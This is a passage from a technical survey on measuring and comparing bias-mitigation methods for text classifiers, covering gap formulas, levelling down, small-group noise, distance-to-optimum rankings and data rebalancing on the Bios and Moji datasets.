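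Papers that use similar-looking formulas can report quite different numbers. Suppose that a classifier recognizes 70% of the women in an occupation and 50% of the men, a gap of 0.20. Some formulas instead measure how far each group is from the average of 0.60, which is 0.10 for both groups. Averaging these deviations gives 0.10, while adding them gives 0.20. *Fair Enough* averages the deviations in its table of formulas but adds them in its experiments. The sum also grows with the number of groups. If two groups have a rate of 70% and two have 50%, the average deviation is still 0.10, but the sum is 0.40.

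*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports the average of the squared gaps on Bios without taking the square root, and calls the result the "GAP score". The gaps of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.03 can therefore appear in a paper as any of these figures:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest gap | 0.25 |
| RMS gap | 0.15 |
| Mean gap | 0.11 |
| RMS of the averaged deviations | 0.07 |
| Mean of the squared gaps | 0.02 |

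A reader who expected an RMS gap could easily conclude, wrongly, that a classifier with a value of 0.02 is nearly fair. Comparing numbers only within a paper is safest, unless two papers clearly use the same formula.

### Gaps that cancel out

A pooled gap, which compares the groups' overall accuracy, can hide large gaps within the classes. Suppose a classifier on Moji correctly classifies 90% of the happy tweets in African American English and 70% of those in standard English, and the rates for sad tweets are reversed. Because the test set is balanced, the classifier is 80% accurate on both dialects, so the pooled gap is zero even though each class has a gap of 20 points. Moji's skewed training data should produce this kind of pattern.

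Zhu and colleagues' results on Bios are similar, with a pooled gap between women and men of less than 2 points but an RMS gap of 15.65 points. Women have the higher true positive rate in 15 occupations and men in 13, so most of the differences cancel. Someone who checked only the accuracy for each gender would conclude that this classifier hardly needs debiasing.

The RMS gap avoids this problem because squares are never negative. But squaring removes the direction of each gap, so we can't use the RMS gap to check whether a classifier tends to favor women in occupations where women are the majority. That requires the signed gaps, or a summary of them such as the correlation De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation.

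### Demographic parity and equalized odds

To test for demographic parity, researchers compare how often the classifier predicts each class for each group:

Parity gap(*c*) = P(*ŷ* = *c* | *z* = women) − P(*ŷ* = *c* | *z* = men)

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* combines the parity gaps for all 28 occupations into the total variation distance, which is half the sum of their absolute values. The distance is 0 if the classifier predicts the same mix of occupations for men and women, and 1 if it never predicts the same occupation for a man and a woman.

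Based on the counts in *Balancing the Scales*, even a perfect classifier would have a distance of about 23% on Bios, while SmolLM2-1.7B, which is inaccurate, has a distance of only 13.3%. Demographic parity makes more sense if the aim is to show a job advertisement to equal shares of men and women.

Equalized odds requires the prediction to be independent of the group once we know the true class:

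P(*ŷ* = *k* | *y* = *c*, *z* = women) = P(*ŷ* = *k* | *y* = *c*, *z* = men) for all classes *c* and *k*

Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds for any kind of prediction, including several classes or a continuous score. With two classes, it requires equal true positive rates (TPRs) and equal false positive rates across groups. On Moji, a sad tweet labelled happy is both a false positive for "happy" and a false negative for "sad", so the false positive rate for one class is 1 minus the TPR for the other. Measuring the TPR gap in both classes therefore tests for equalized odds.

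On Bios, equalized odds is much stricter than equal opportunity. The female surgeons that the classifier misses would have to end up in the same wrong occupations, at the same rates, as the male ones. Researchers can simplify this by treating each occupation as a yes-or-no question and comparing false positive rates:

FPR(*c*, *g*) = P(*ŷ* = *c* | *y* ≠ *c*, *z* = *g*)

But the gap in false positive rates depends on which other jobs each group has. If a classifier often mistook nurses for physicians, regardless of gender, its false positive rate for "physician" would be higher among women just because a larger share of women are nurses.

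### Levelling down

A performance gap between two groups can close because the classifier gets better for the group it served badly, or because it gets worse for the other group. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the second case levelling down. Their main objection is that it can harm some people without helping anyone else. They blame it on measuring fairness only as a difference between groups, which doesn't show how well the classifier serves either group.

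Zhu and colleagues tested for this on Bios with a set of criteria called xGAP-Debias. A method passes the basic test if it narrows the gap without lowering performance for the group that was worse off at the start. It passes the advanced test if it also avoids lowering performance for the other group. They applied four methods, ran each one five times and reported the averages, in percent for the rates and in points for the gap:

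| | Baseline | Equal opportunity | Separate classifiers | Swapped gender words | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.9 | 72.8 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 78.1 |
| RMS gap | 15.7 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.1 |
| Women's accuracy | 80.6 | 73.4 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
| Men's accuracy | 78.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 76.8 |

The first method applies Hardt and colleagues' criterion, the second trains a separate classifier for each gender, and the third adds copies of the training biographies with the gender words swapped. The equal opportunity method and INLP, the projection method, reduced the RMS gap by similar amounts, but the equal opportunity method lowered accuracy by about 7 points for both genders, while INLP lowered it by less than 2.

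Among surgeons and nurses, the equal opportunity method almost closed the gap between men's and women's true positive rates, mainly by lowering the higher rate. For surgeons, the men's rate fell from 62.4% to 40.2%, while the women's rose only from 36.1% to 36.9%. For nurses, the women's rate fell by more than 10 points to match the men's, which also fell slightly. Debiasing does not have to lower the higher rate. With swapped gender words, the rate for female rappers rose from 68.5% to 82.6%, and the rate for male rappers barely changed. But 82.6% matches 19 correct answers out of 23, so this improvement probably reflects only three or four biographies.

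No method passed even the basic test in more than half of the occupations. The test is strict by design, because it counts any drop as harm. The separate classifiers passed most often, and they changed almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat their criteria as a minimum requirement rather than a way to find the best method. A more informative result is that the first three methods each widened the gap in 39% of the occupations, compared with 14% for INLP, even though all four reduced the RMS gap.

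In a more extreme case from Han and colleagues' experiments, the fairest INLP model they could select had a fairness score of almost exactly 100% and an accuracy of 29.8%. This accuracy roughly matches the share of professors in the data, so the model probably predicted "professor" nearly every time.

Whether levelling down is harmful depends on the use. A patient who needs a correct diagnosis is not helped by less accurate diagnoses for other people. But recruiters have a limited number of jobs to fill. If they contacted only the people whom Zhu and colleagues' baseline recognized as surgeons, about 9% of the surgeons they reached would be women. With the equal opportunity method, that share would be about 14%, close to the women's share of all surgeons in Bios. Female surgeons would face fewer competitors, even though the classifier found hardly any more of them. The recruiters would also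 miss many more qualified people.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum rate that the classifier must reach for every group, instead of requiring equal rates. Reporting each group's true positive rate before and after debiasing is a simple way to detect levelling down. A smaller gap between groups is not enough to detect it, and neither is a summary such as the distance to the optimum (DTO), which combines performance and fairness in one number.

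### How far the measures agree

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers for *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* and found that 22 fairness measures were variations on three basic comparisons: between pairs of groups, between each group and a background such as the whole test set, or among all groups at once. They then applied many of these measures to two sentiment classifiers and a program that finds names in text. The test sentences came from templates that mention different identities, so the experiment concerns bias triggered by mentioning an identity rather than bias against the people who write the text.

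The type of error a measure counts made the biggest difference. For sentences that mention cisgender people, a measure based on missed positive sentences showed a clear bias in one sentiment classifier, while a measure based on false positives showed none. Both results were correct because the classifier treated this group differently only when the sentence was positive.

Other differences were artifacts of the formulas. Two popular measures add up the differences for all groups without dividing by the number of groups, so testing more groups makes a classifier look more biased. A third compares every pair of groups but divides by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. The eight gender groups in the experiment form 28 pairs, so the result is 3.5 times too large. For the 13 disability groups, it is six times too large. Averages, however, can understate a severe problem that affects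 only one group.

Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) looked at agreement on Bios in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* They drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, and trained a separate DistilBERT classifier (a smaller version of BERT) on 70% of each sample. On the remaining 30%, they measured the TPR gap, the parity gap and the gap in predictive parity, which compares precision:

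PP(*c*, *g*) = P(*y* = *c* | *ŷ* = *c*, *z* = *g*)

In the largest samples, all three measures showed an average gap that favored men for surgeons and women for physicians. The researchers had expected either no gap for physicians or one that favored men. A plausible explanation is that the classifiers used gender to distinguish the two jobs, predicting "physician" more readily for women and "surgeon" more readily for men. For software engineers, poets, architects, attorneys and nurses, the same classifiers favored men by some measures and women by others.

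The measures also gave conflicting results about debiasing. When Jourdan and colleagues gave everyone the same first name and pronouns, the TPR gap for surgeons shrank but the precision gap grew. The classifiers predicted "surgeon" for more women, so they correctly identified more female surgeons but also mislabelled more women who were not surgeons. The two gaps moved in opposite directions in 14 occupations. Someone who judged the method by precision alone could conclude that it had worsened the bias against female surgeons.

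The make-up of the test set affects some measures far more than others. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) tested one classifier on the original Bios test set and on two versions with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, one made by repeating biographies and the other by removing some.

| Measure | Original | Repeated | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute TPR gaps | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
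| Correlation of TPR gaps with share of women | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sum of absolute precision gaps | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Correlation of precision gaps with share of women | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |

The TPR gaps hardly moved, because each true positive rate depends only on people of one gender in one occupation. Precision also depends on how many people of each gender have the job. In the original data, male nurses are rare, so a few men wrongly labeled as nurses make up a large share of all men given that label. With as many male nurses as female ones, the same mistakes make up a much smaller share, and the correlation changes sign. Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced test sets for measuring bias, but a company that wants to know how often its predictions will be wrong should test on the mix of people it expects to encounter.

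These experiments suggest that one fairness measure can't substitute for another. Yet in a review of 36 papers on reducing bias, Orgad and Belinkov found that those testing an actual task typically used no more than three measures, usually without explaining the choice.

### Noise from small groups

Even when a classifier treats two groups identically, their measured rates will differ a little by chance. A single gap is as likely to be too high as too low, so these errors tend to average out. But when researchers take absolute values or squares of the gaps, chance differences in either direction make the classifier look less fair. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that six common summaries of the differences between groups all overestimate the true differences on average, and that the problem is worst when the groups are small.

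For a squared TPR gap, the expected result is

E[measured gap²] = true gap² + TPR₁(1 − TPR₁)/*n*₁ + TPR₂(1 − TPR₂)/*n*₂

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of test texts from each group in that class. Suppose that a classifier recognized exactly 70% of both men and women in every occupation. On the standard Bios test set of about 99,000 biographies, this formula implies an RMS gap of about 4 points, although the true gap is zero. On a test set of 3,000 biographies, it would be more than 20 points.

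The extra term matters most for fair classifiers. Subtracting it would reduce a measured RMS gap of 15.7 points to about 15.2, but a gap of 5 points to about 3. Noise can therefore hide part of the improvement from a good debiasing method. It probably affects the ranking of methods less, because researchers normally test all the methods on the same biographies, so the methods share much of the noise.

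Jourdan and colleagues' samples show how unstable these measurements can be. A sample of 10,000 biographies contained 51 female surgeons, about 15 of them in the test portion. The TPR gap favored male surgeons in most of these small samples but female surgeons in some. The parity gap varied much less, and the researchers recommend it for small datasets. This advice seems doubtful. The parity gap is steadier partly because it compares two small shares of large groups, such as the share of all women whom the classifier labels as surgeons. It also measures something different from the TPR gap, as Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge in discussing the limits of their advice.

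Another common response is to leave out small groups. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026), for example, keeps a Bios occupation only if the test set has at least 200 people of each gender. Applying this rule to all 28 occupations would remove the ten smallest, which have an average gap of 18 points in Zhu and colleagues' baseline, compared with 8 points for the rest. Dropping them would reduce the RMS gap from 15.7 to 12.6 without any debiasing, nearly as large a reduction as INLP achieved. Noise explains some of the larger gaps in small occupations, but the rule could also hide real failures.

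Lum and colleagues instead estimate the extra term and subtract it. They focus on the variance of performance across groups, but the same reasoning applies to squared gaps. They also warn against calculating uncertainty with the standard bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data, because each resample adds more noise to the noise already in the data. In simulations with 100 groups with equal true performance, the usual 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even when they used the corrected estimate. Intervals that also corrected for the resampling noise contained it at least 99% of the time.

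### Which measures suit which task

Czarnowska and colleagues recommend identifying the question and the harm before choosing a metric. In recruitment, missing a qualified surgeon is a false negative, so the TPR gap is a natural choice. For a classifier that removes toxic comments, the main worry may be that it also removes harmless ones, which calls for measuring false positive rates.

For Bios, it makes sense to report accuracy, macro-averaged F1, the RMS gap, and the true positive rate (TPR) for each occupation and gender. The largest gap is less reliable, because it may well come from an occupation with only a few dozen people of one gender in the test set. For Moji, accuracy and the TPR gaps in both classes cover most of what we need, because the test set is balanced and has no small groups.

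Reviews with one to five stars have an order that true positive rates ignore. Predicting four stars for a five-star review counts as the same failure as predicting one star. A useful addition is the average error in stars for each true rating and group:

Error(*c*, *g*) = E[*ŷ* − *c* | *y* = *c*, *z* = *g*]

If this were −0.3 for women's five-star reviews and −0.6 for men's, the classifier would underestimate how satisfied these men are. Han and colleagues note that researchers can skip combining classes when the labels are continuous. For star ratings, it is better to keep the true ratings separate, because some groups on Trustpilot give more positive ratings than others, and an average over all reviews would mix the classifier's errors with real differences in opinion.

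Researchers cannot measure equal opportunity directly without group labels. They can instead estimate the probability that each review's author belongs to a group, for instance from a first name, and weight the review by that probability. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that inaccurate probabilities distort the resulting gaps, and derives a range of plausible values for the error. Templates like those of Czarnowska and colleagues need no information about authors, but they test only for bias triggered by mentioning a group. Otherwise, researchers can use a measure that needs no demographic groups, such as the 10th-percentile accuracy in WILDS.

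## Choosing a model from each method and ranking the methods

Most debiasing methods have a strength setting that trades performance for fairness. For INLP, it is the number of projections. For adversarial training, which trains the encoder to make a second network fail at predicting the group, it is the weight given to that objective. Other methods have a target level of fairness, or a setting for how far to shift the training data toward a balanced mix. Researchers can compare all the models each method produces across its settings, or pick one model from each method.

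### Trade-off curves

Researchers usually plot each model as a point, with performance on one axis and fairness on the other. Fairness is often 1 minus the RMS gap, so higher is better on both axes. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier, and joining them gives the method's trade-off curve. In *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tried seven strengths of adversarial training on Moji, and only two of the resulting models were on the method's frontier.

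If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, the first method is better by these two measures. Often the curves cross, and then each method is better within some range. Some methods, such as downsampling and reweighting as Shen and colleagues used them, have no strength setting, so each gives a single point instead of a curve.

Choosing the frontier models by their test results makes the curve too optimistic, because some models reach the frontier by luck. Suppose 50 settings are equally good, and their measured gaps vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 50 will look about 2.2 points better than the average, while the best of five will look only about 1.2 points better. A method with more settings to try therefore gets a more flattering curve. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the frontier models on validation data and then plotting those models'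 test results.

### Distance to the optimum and the FF-score

Two common formulas reduce a model's performance and fairness to one number. The distance to the optimum (DTO) is the straight-line distance to the point where both are perfect:

DTO = √[(1 − performance)² + (1 − fairness)²]

The undebiased baseline of Shen and colleagues has a micro-averaged F1 of 82.19% on Bios, which equals its accuracy because every biography gets exactly one predicted class. Its RMS gap is 16.68 points. Its DTO, where lower is better, is therefore √(0.1781² + 0.1668²) ≈ 0.24, or 24.4 in percentage points.

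The FF-score, which Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, report alongside DTO, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness:

FF = 2 × accuracy × fairness / (accuracy + fairness)

It is 0.83 for the same baseline, and higher is better. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so perfect fairness can't fully make up for poor accuracy.

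If one model dominates another, it scores better on both formulas. The formulas can disagree when one model is more accurate and the other is fairer. In Kuzmin and colleagues' results on a balanced two-class version of Bios, rebalancing the training data gives the best DTO (8.0, against 8.4 for an adversarial method), but the adversarial method has the better FF-score (94.9 against 94.6). These differences are smaller than some of the variation between training runs, so it would be unwise to name a winner from either score.

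### Moving the ideal point

DTO also depends on where we put the ideal point and how we scale the axes. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues suggest using the best performance any model achieves as the ideal, since no method is likely to reach 100%, although they use 100% in their own case study. They also recommend putting performance and fairness on the same scale.

The first two columns of numbers below are Shen and colleagues' results on Bios, and the other three are distances calculated from those results. FairBatch adjusts how often each group appears during training. EO-CLA and EO-GLB, which Shen and colleagues proposed, penalize differences in training loss between groups.

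| Method | Micro-F1 | RMS gap | DTO, ideal F1 of 100 | DTO, ideal F1 of 82.19 | DTO, stretched axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undebiased baseline | 82.19 | 16.68 | 24.4 | 16.7 | 0.99 |
| INLP | 79.54 | 13.52 | 24.5 | 13.8 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial training | 79.72 | 16.78 | 26.3 | 17.0 | 1.08 |
| Downsampling | 78.48 | 9.17 | 23.4 | 9.9 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting | 76.18 | 8.58 | 25.3 | 10.5 | 1.00 |
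| FairBatch | 81.82 | 10.80 | 21.1 | 10.8 | 0.28 |
| EO-CLA | 81.52 | 12.80 | 22.5 | 12.8 | 0.53 |
| EO-GLB | 81.74 | 12.72 | 22.3 | 12.7 | 0.51 |

With an ideal F1 of 100, FairBatch ranks first and reweighting seventh, behind the baseline. If the ideal is 82.19, downsampling ranks first and reweighting second. The rankings change because DTO squares the distances. A fall in F1 from 82 to 81 adds 37 to the squared distance (19² − 18²) when the ideal is 100, but only 1 when the ideal is 82. With the lower ideal, the first few points of lost F1 therefore add little to the distance.

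In the last column, each axis runs from 0 for the worst of the eight models to 1 for the best, which also changes the ideal gap from 0 to 8.58. FairBatch is first again and reweighting returns to seventh. With this scaling, the result depends on which models are compared, because one very bad model stretches the axis and shrinks the differences between the others.

The ranking also depends on the formula and the performance measure. Reweighting (83.1) and INLP (82.9) rank above the baseline (82.8) by FF-score but below it by DTO with an ideal of 100. If we keep that ideal but replace micro-averaged F1 with macro-averaged F1, downsampling falls from fourth to seventh because it does badly on the rarer occupations. FairBatch ranks first with either average.

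### The area under the curve

Han and colleagues propose comparing methods by AUC-PFC, the area under the performance–fairness curve, which does not require picking a model from each method. A larger area is better. Moving the ideal point changes the area between the curve and that point by the same amount for every method, so the ranking stays the same.

The full area under the curve counts models that nobody would use, such as one with 40% accuracy and almost perfect fairness. Han and colleagues therefore define a partial AUC-PFC, which counts only the part of the curve that meets a condition, such as an accuracy above 49% or a minimum level of fairness. This is probably more useful in practice, but someone has to choose the condition, and that choice may change which method ranks first.

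Trade-off curves can also lead to a different choice than DTO does. In the *fairlib* experiments on Bios, Shen and colleagues got the smallest DTO from BTEO, which balances the groups in the training data. But from the trade-off curves, they concluded that EO-CLA could be the best choice, because it was much fairer than the others at comparable performance.

### Seven rules applied to four methods

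Han and colleagues' test of seven selection rules, mentioned earlier, used a version of Bios with four groups, which combine gender with whether the subject comes from a wealthy country. Earlier researchers had inferred the country from the first sentence of each biography. Only about 30% of the biographies have both labels, which leaves 72,578 for training.

The four methods were INLP and three kinds of adversarial training. ADV uses one network to guess the group, DADV uses several that must differ from each other, and A-ADV also gives the guessing network the true class. Han and colleagues used the rules to choose models on the development data, then calculated each chosen model's DTO on the test data, with 100% accuracy and 100% fairness as the ideal. The thresholds are relative to the undebiased baseline, which had 82% accuracy and a fairness score of 58%.

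| Rule for picking the model | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 | A-ADV |
| Most accurate | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | INLP |
| Most accurate with fairness up by at least 5% | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 | A-ADV |
| Most accurate with fairness up by at least 10% | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 | A-ADV |
| Fairest | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 | DADV |
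| Fairest with accuracy down by at most 5% | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 | DADV |
| Fairest with accuracy down by at most 10% | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | ADV |

Some of these wins are weak evidence of how well a method debiases. The most accurate model from each method hardly differs from the baseline, and all four have an accuracy between 81.3% and 81.5%. INLP ranks first among these models because its model is 3 to 4 points fairer than the others. Under the "fairest" rule, A-ADV reaches a fairness of 99.0% but an accuracy of only 37.9%. DADV wins with a fairness of 88.6% and an accuracy of 61.8%, partly because its settings never produced such an extreme model.

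The development results, which Han and colleagues also report, make the ranking look even less stable. Under four of the seven rules, a different method comes first on the development data than on the test data, and INLP never comes first. When accuracy may fall by up to 10%, A-ADV is first on the development data but last on the test data. Small groups are a likely cause. The training data contain 221 rappers, only about two of them in the smallest of the four groups, so the test data probably contain about one such person. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which of these methods is better.

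By AUC-PFC, DADV ranks first with 44.5, followed by A-ADV with 44.0, ADV with 43.6 and INLP with 39.8. If the area covers accuracies from about 30% to 82%, the range of the selected models, DADV leads A-ADV by about 1 point of fairness at a typical accuracy. A-ADV's fairness often varied by several points between training runs, so DADV's lead could easily be due to chance, though INLP's last place looks more secure.

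### Fair tuning

A fair comparison gives each method a similar amount of tuning. This should cover ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, as well as the debiasing strength. The undebiased baseline needs tuning too. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a comparison on images and on models that combine images with text, searched separately for the best settings for every method on every dataset. The search took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. The paper warns that using the same basic training settings for all methods and datasets, as many earlier studies did, can bias a comparison.

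Better tuning can reverse the ranking of two methods. In their paper on EO-CLA, Shen and colleagues reported RMS gaps on Moji of 10.8 points for EO-CLA and 30.6 for DADV. In their later *fairlib* experiments, which had a larger tuning budget and a different selection rule, EO-CLA's gap was still 10.8, but DADV's fell to 9.6. On Bios, DADV's gap fell from 16.8, no better than the baseline, to 9.4, while EO-CLA's fell from 12.8 to 11.1. EO-CLA's lead over DADV in the first paper therefore came mostly from how the researchers had tuned and selected the models.

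Researchers should make all these choices on the development data and use the test data only once, at the end. They should also state the selection rule in advance. In the EO-CLA paper, the rule was to reduce bias while keeping accuracy as close as possible to the best the method could achieve. Researchers applying this rule must still judge how close is close enough, and the paper leaves a more robust rule to future work.

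Training also depends on random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so researchers repeat it with several random seeds. Fairness usually varies much more than accuracy across these runs. Over ten runs of the baseline without debiasing on Bios, Shen and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.04 points for micro-F1 and 0.46 for the RMS gap. For FairBatch, the figures were 0.07 and 1.04. The 95% intervals for FairBatch's averages would be about 81.8 to 81.9 for F1 and about 10.1 to 11.5 for the gap. Papers should therefore report intervals for the gap as well as for accuracy. The gaps of EO-CLA (12.8) and EO-GLB (12.7) are indistinguishable on this evidence.

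A reported standard deviation of zero may mean that the researchers did only one run. The *fairlib* results list INLP with a standard deviation of 0 because it was run once, and Shen and colleagues explain that its results at a given number of projections depend heavily on the seed. In the EO-CLA paper, INLP's gap on Moji had a standard deviation of 3.5 points over ten runs.

Repeating the training does not show how much the result depends on the particular test texts. Researchers need to estimate that uncertainty from the test sample, using the corrections for small groups described earlier. When comparing two methods, it helps to calculate an interval for the difference between their scores on the same texts, because the scores share much of the noise.

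### Changing only the evaluation

A fairness score can change a great deal even when the model stays the same. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained 61,440 models to predict from US census data whether someone has public health insurance, with race as the protected attribute. They then evaluated every model in 28 ways, which combined three decisions:

- whether to compare all racial groups separately, or white people with everyone else
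- whether to leave certain small groups out of the test data
- which people to test on, for example everyone, only US citizens or only people in Los Angeles

The fairness measure was the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate, so it runs from 0 (fair) to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 on the full test data when the groups were compared separately, but 0.02 when white people were compared with everyone else. Someone who wanted this model to look fair could report only the second score, a practice Simson and colleagues call fairness hacking.

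The effect is probably smaller on Bios, which has only two genders. With many groups, the measure is the largest gap between any two, and a tiny group can easily produce a very large gap by chance. Testing only people in Los Angeles also measures something different from testing everyone. But researchers who work with text make similar decisions when they drop rare occupations or leave out people aged 35 to 45. Simson and colleagues recommend reporting the scores from all the plausible evaluations, which takes little extra compute because nobody has to retrain the model.

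### Combining results across tasks

To rank methods over several tasks, researchers usually average the scores, average the ranks, or count how often each method wins. These approaches can produce different winners even with two tasks. The DTO figures below come from the *fairlib* experiments, which compared eight debiasing methods and the baseline. The averages are calculated from those figures.

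| Method | Moji | Bios | Average DTO | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTEO | 27.5 (7th) | 18.7 (1st) | 23.1 | 4 |
| DADV | 26.3 (1st) | 20.4 (2nd) | 23.3 | 1.5 |
| INLP | 30.3 (8th) | 21.0 (5th) | 25.7 | 6.5 |
| Undebiased baseline | 47.7 (9th) | 23.2 (8th) | 35.4 | 8.5 |

BTEO has the best average DTO of the nine methods, and DADV has the best average rank. On Moji, six methods are within 1 point of each other and BTEO is just behind them, so a small difference in DTO puts it in seventh place. Average ranks don't reflect the size of the differences, and they depend on which methods are compared. If we kept only the four methods in the table, BTEO and DADV would tie with an average rank of 1.5.

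Average scores keep the size of the differences but give more weight to tasks where the scores vary widely. The nine DTO scores span 21 points on Moji and only 5 on Bios, so one bad result on Moji could outweigh a clear lead on Bios. Counting wins treats a method that always comes a close second the same as one that always comes last. Because so few text datasets are in common use, it is better to show each task's result than to rely on any of these summaries.

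### A large comparison on tabular data

The broadest comparison of this kind uses five tables of personal data instead of text. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods, some of them variants of one another, on eight tasks from these tables, such as predicting income or credit risk. They used seven types of classifier and repeated each experiment 50 times with new splits into training and test data.

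The methods significantly lowered performance in 53% of cases, averaged over 11 performance measures, and significantly improved fairness in only 46%, averaged over four fairness measures. The rankings depended heavily on the measure. LFR, a method that hides group information in the data, had an average rank of 2 for demographic parity but 15 for the difference in error rates between groups.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether each method beats a deliberately crude way of reducing bias, replacing a random share of the predictions with the most common class. This check would work for text too. On Bios, replacing about 23% of the undebiased baseline's predictions with "professor" would shrink its RMS gap from 16.7 to 12.8 points but lower its accuracy from 82% to about 70%. EO-CLA reaches the same gap with an accuracy of 81.5%, so it clearly beats this crude trade of accuracy for fairness.

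In the tabular experiments, reweighting either beat this crude approach or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of cases, more often than any other method. But it had the best trade-off, alone or tied, in only 13% of cases. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training examples and then optimizes for performance and fairness together, had the best trade-off most often, in 30% of cases including ties. Reweighting therefore ranks first for dependability, and Fairway for number of wins. Ties were so common that the shares for all 17 methods add up to more than 200%. In 25% of all cases, debiasing made both fairness and performance worse.

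There are good reasons not to apply these rankings to text. Each task has only two classes, and the classifiers use tabular data and no pre-trained encoder. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for standard descriptions of debiasing methods, also notes that recent work found three of the five datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit) unsuitable for comparing such methods. Six of the eight tasks come from those three. Simson and colleagues explain that one problem with Adult is its arbitrary income cutoff of $50,000, which strongly affects prediction accuracy for certain groups.

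Debiasing may also work differently on tables. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that all eight methods it tested on tabular tasks tended to raise the true positive rate for the disadvantaged group and lower it for the advantaged group. It contrasts this with earlier findings on text and images, where debiasing typically lowered performance for both groups, as INLP and the equal opportunity method did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment on Bios. A method that does well on tables by shifting correct predictions from one group to the other could therefore rank differently on biographies or tweets.

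## Methods that change the training data or the training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier to lower its average loss over the training texts. The usual loss for one text is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Large groups dominate this average. Some debiasing methods change which texts are included in the average or how much weight each one gets, while others add a second term that penalizes differences between groups. Almost all of them produce a classifier that needs only the text when it is in use.

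### Balancing the training data

Balancing needs a class label and a group label for every training text. Researchers count the texts with each combination of class and group, *n*(*c*, *g*), and give the rare combinations more influence. The simplest rule weights each text by the inverse of its combination's frequency:

weight(*c*, *g*) = *N* / [*K* × *n*(*c*, *g*)]

where *N* is the number of texts and *K* the number of combinations. Moji has four combinations. Happy tweets in African American English and sad tweets in standard English each make up 40% of the training data, so they get a weight of 1 / (4 × 0.4) = 0.625. The other two combinations each make up 10% and get a weight of 1 / (4 × 0.1) = 2.5. All four then carry 25% of the total weight, and guessing sentiment from dialect works half the time instead of 80% of the time. Downsampling produces the same mix by discarding tweets. It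 keeps 10,000 of each combination, or 40,000 of the original 100,000.

Downsampling and reweighting both work well on Moji. In the paper that introduced EO-CLA, Shen and colleagues report that each raised accuracy from 72.1% to 76.2%. The RMS gap fell from 40.2 points to 15.0 with downsampling and 14.7 with reweighting, so most of the bias came from the skewed mix in the training data. The remaining 15 points or so may come from the encoder, or from emoji labels that are wrong more often for one dialect.

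Bios is harder because the occupations differ so much in size. The rule above would give each female rapper a weight of about 52 and each female professor a weight of 0.13. *Balancing out Bias* proposes a milder rule that balances the groups within each class but leaves the classes as they are:

weight(*c*, *g*) = *n*(*c*) / [*G* × *n*(*c*, *g*)]

where *n*(*c*) is the number of texts in the class and *G* the number of groups. A female rapper now gets a weight of 5.2 and a male one 0.55. On Moji the two rules are identical, because the classes are already equal in size. On Bios they gave these results:

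| Training data | Texts | Accuracy | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 257,000 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Genders balanced within occupations, by weights | 257,000 | 75.7 | 13.9 |
| Genders balanced within occupations, by downsampling | 37,000 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| All combinations equal, by weights | 257,000 | 74.7 | 7.4 |
| All combinations equal, by downsampling | 5,000 | 66.1 | 10.9 |

With the milder rule, downsampling beat reweighting on both measures, even though it discarded 86% of the biographies. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that resampling works better than reweighting when a model learns from small random batches, although the two are statistically equivalent. With reweighting, a rare text with a large weight causes a large adjustment to the model in any batch that contains it and none in the other batches.

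Downsampling discards too much data when the smallest combination of occupation and gender is tiny. Making all combinations equal leaves only 88 biographies in each, because that is the number of female rappers. The milder rule also seems to have scaled everything to the most uneven occupation, since trimming only the larger gender in each occupation would have left 69,000 biographies of professors alone.

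Balancing usually has no setting for how strongly it debiases, but it takes little compute. Downsampling with the milder rule cut training time by 20% to 30%, while adversarial training with several networks took 109 times as long as ordinary training on Moji.

*Balancing out Bias* also tests a "gated" model, which has one shared encoder and a separate encoder for each group. Without balancing, it relied on dialect even more than the baseline did, with a gap on Moji of 65.2 points compared with the baseline's 31.0. With balancing, the gap fell to 13.8, compared with 21.5 from balancing alone. But this model requires each author's group as an input when it makes a prediction, which is often impractical and sometimes illegal.

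### Swapping gender words

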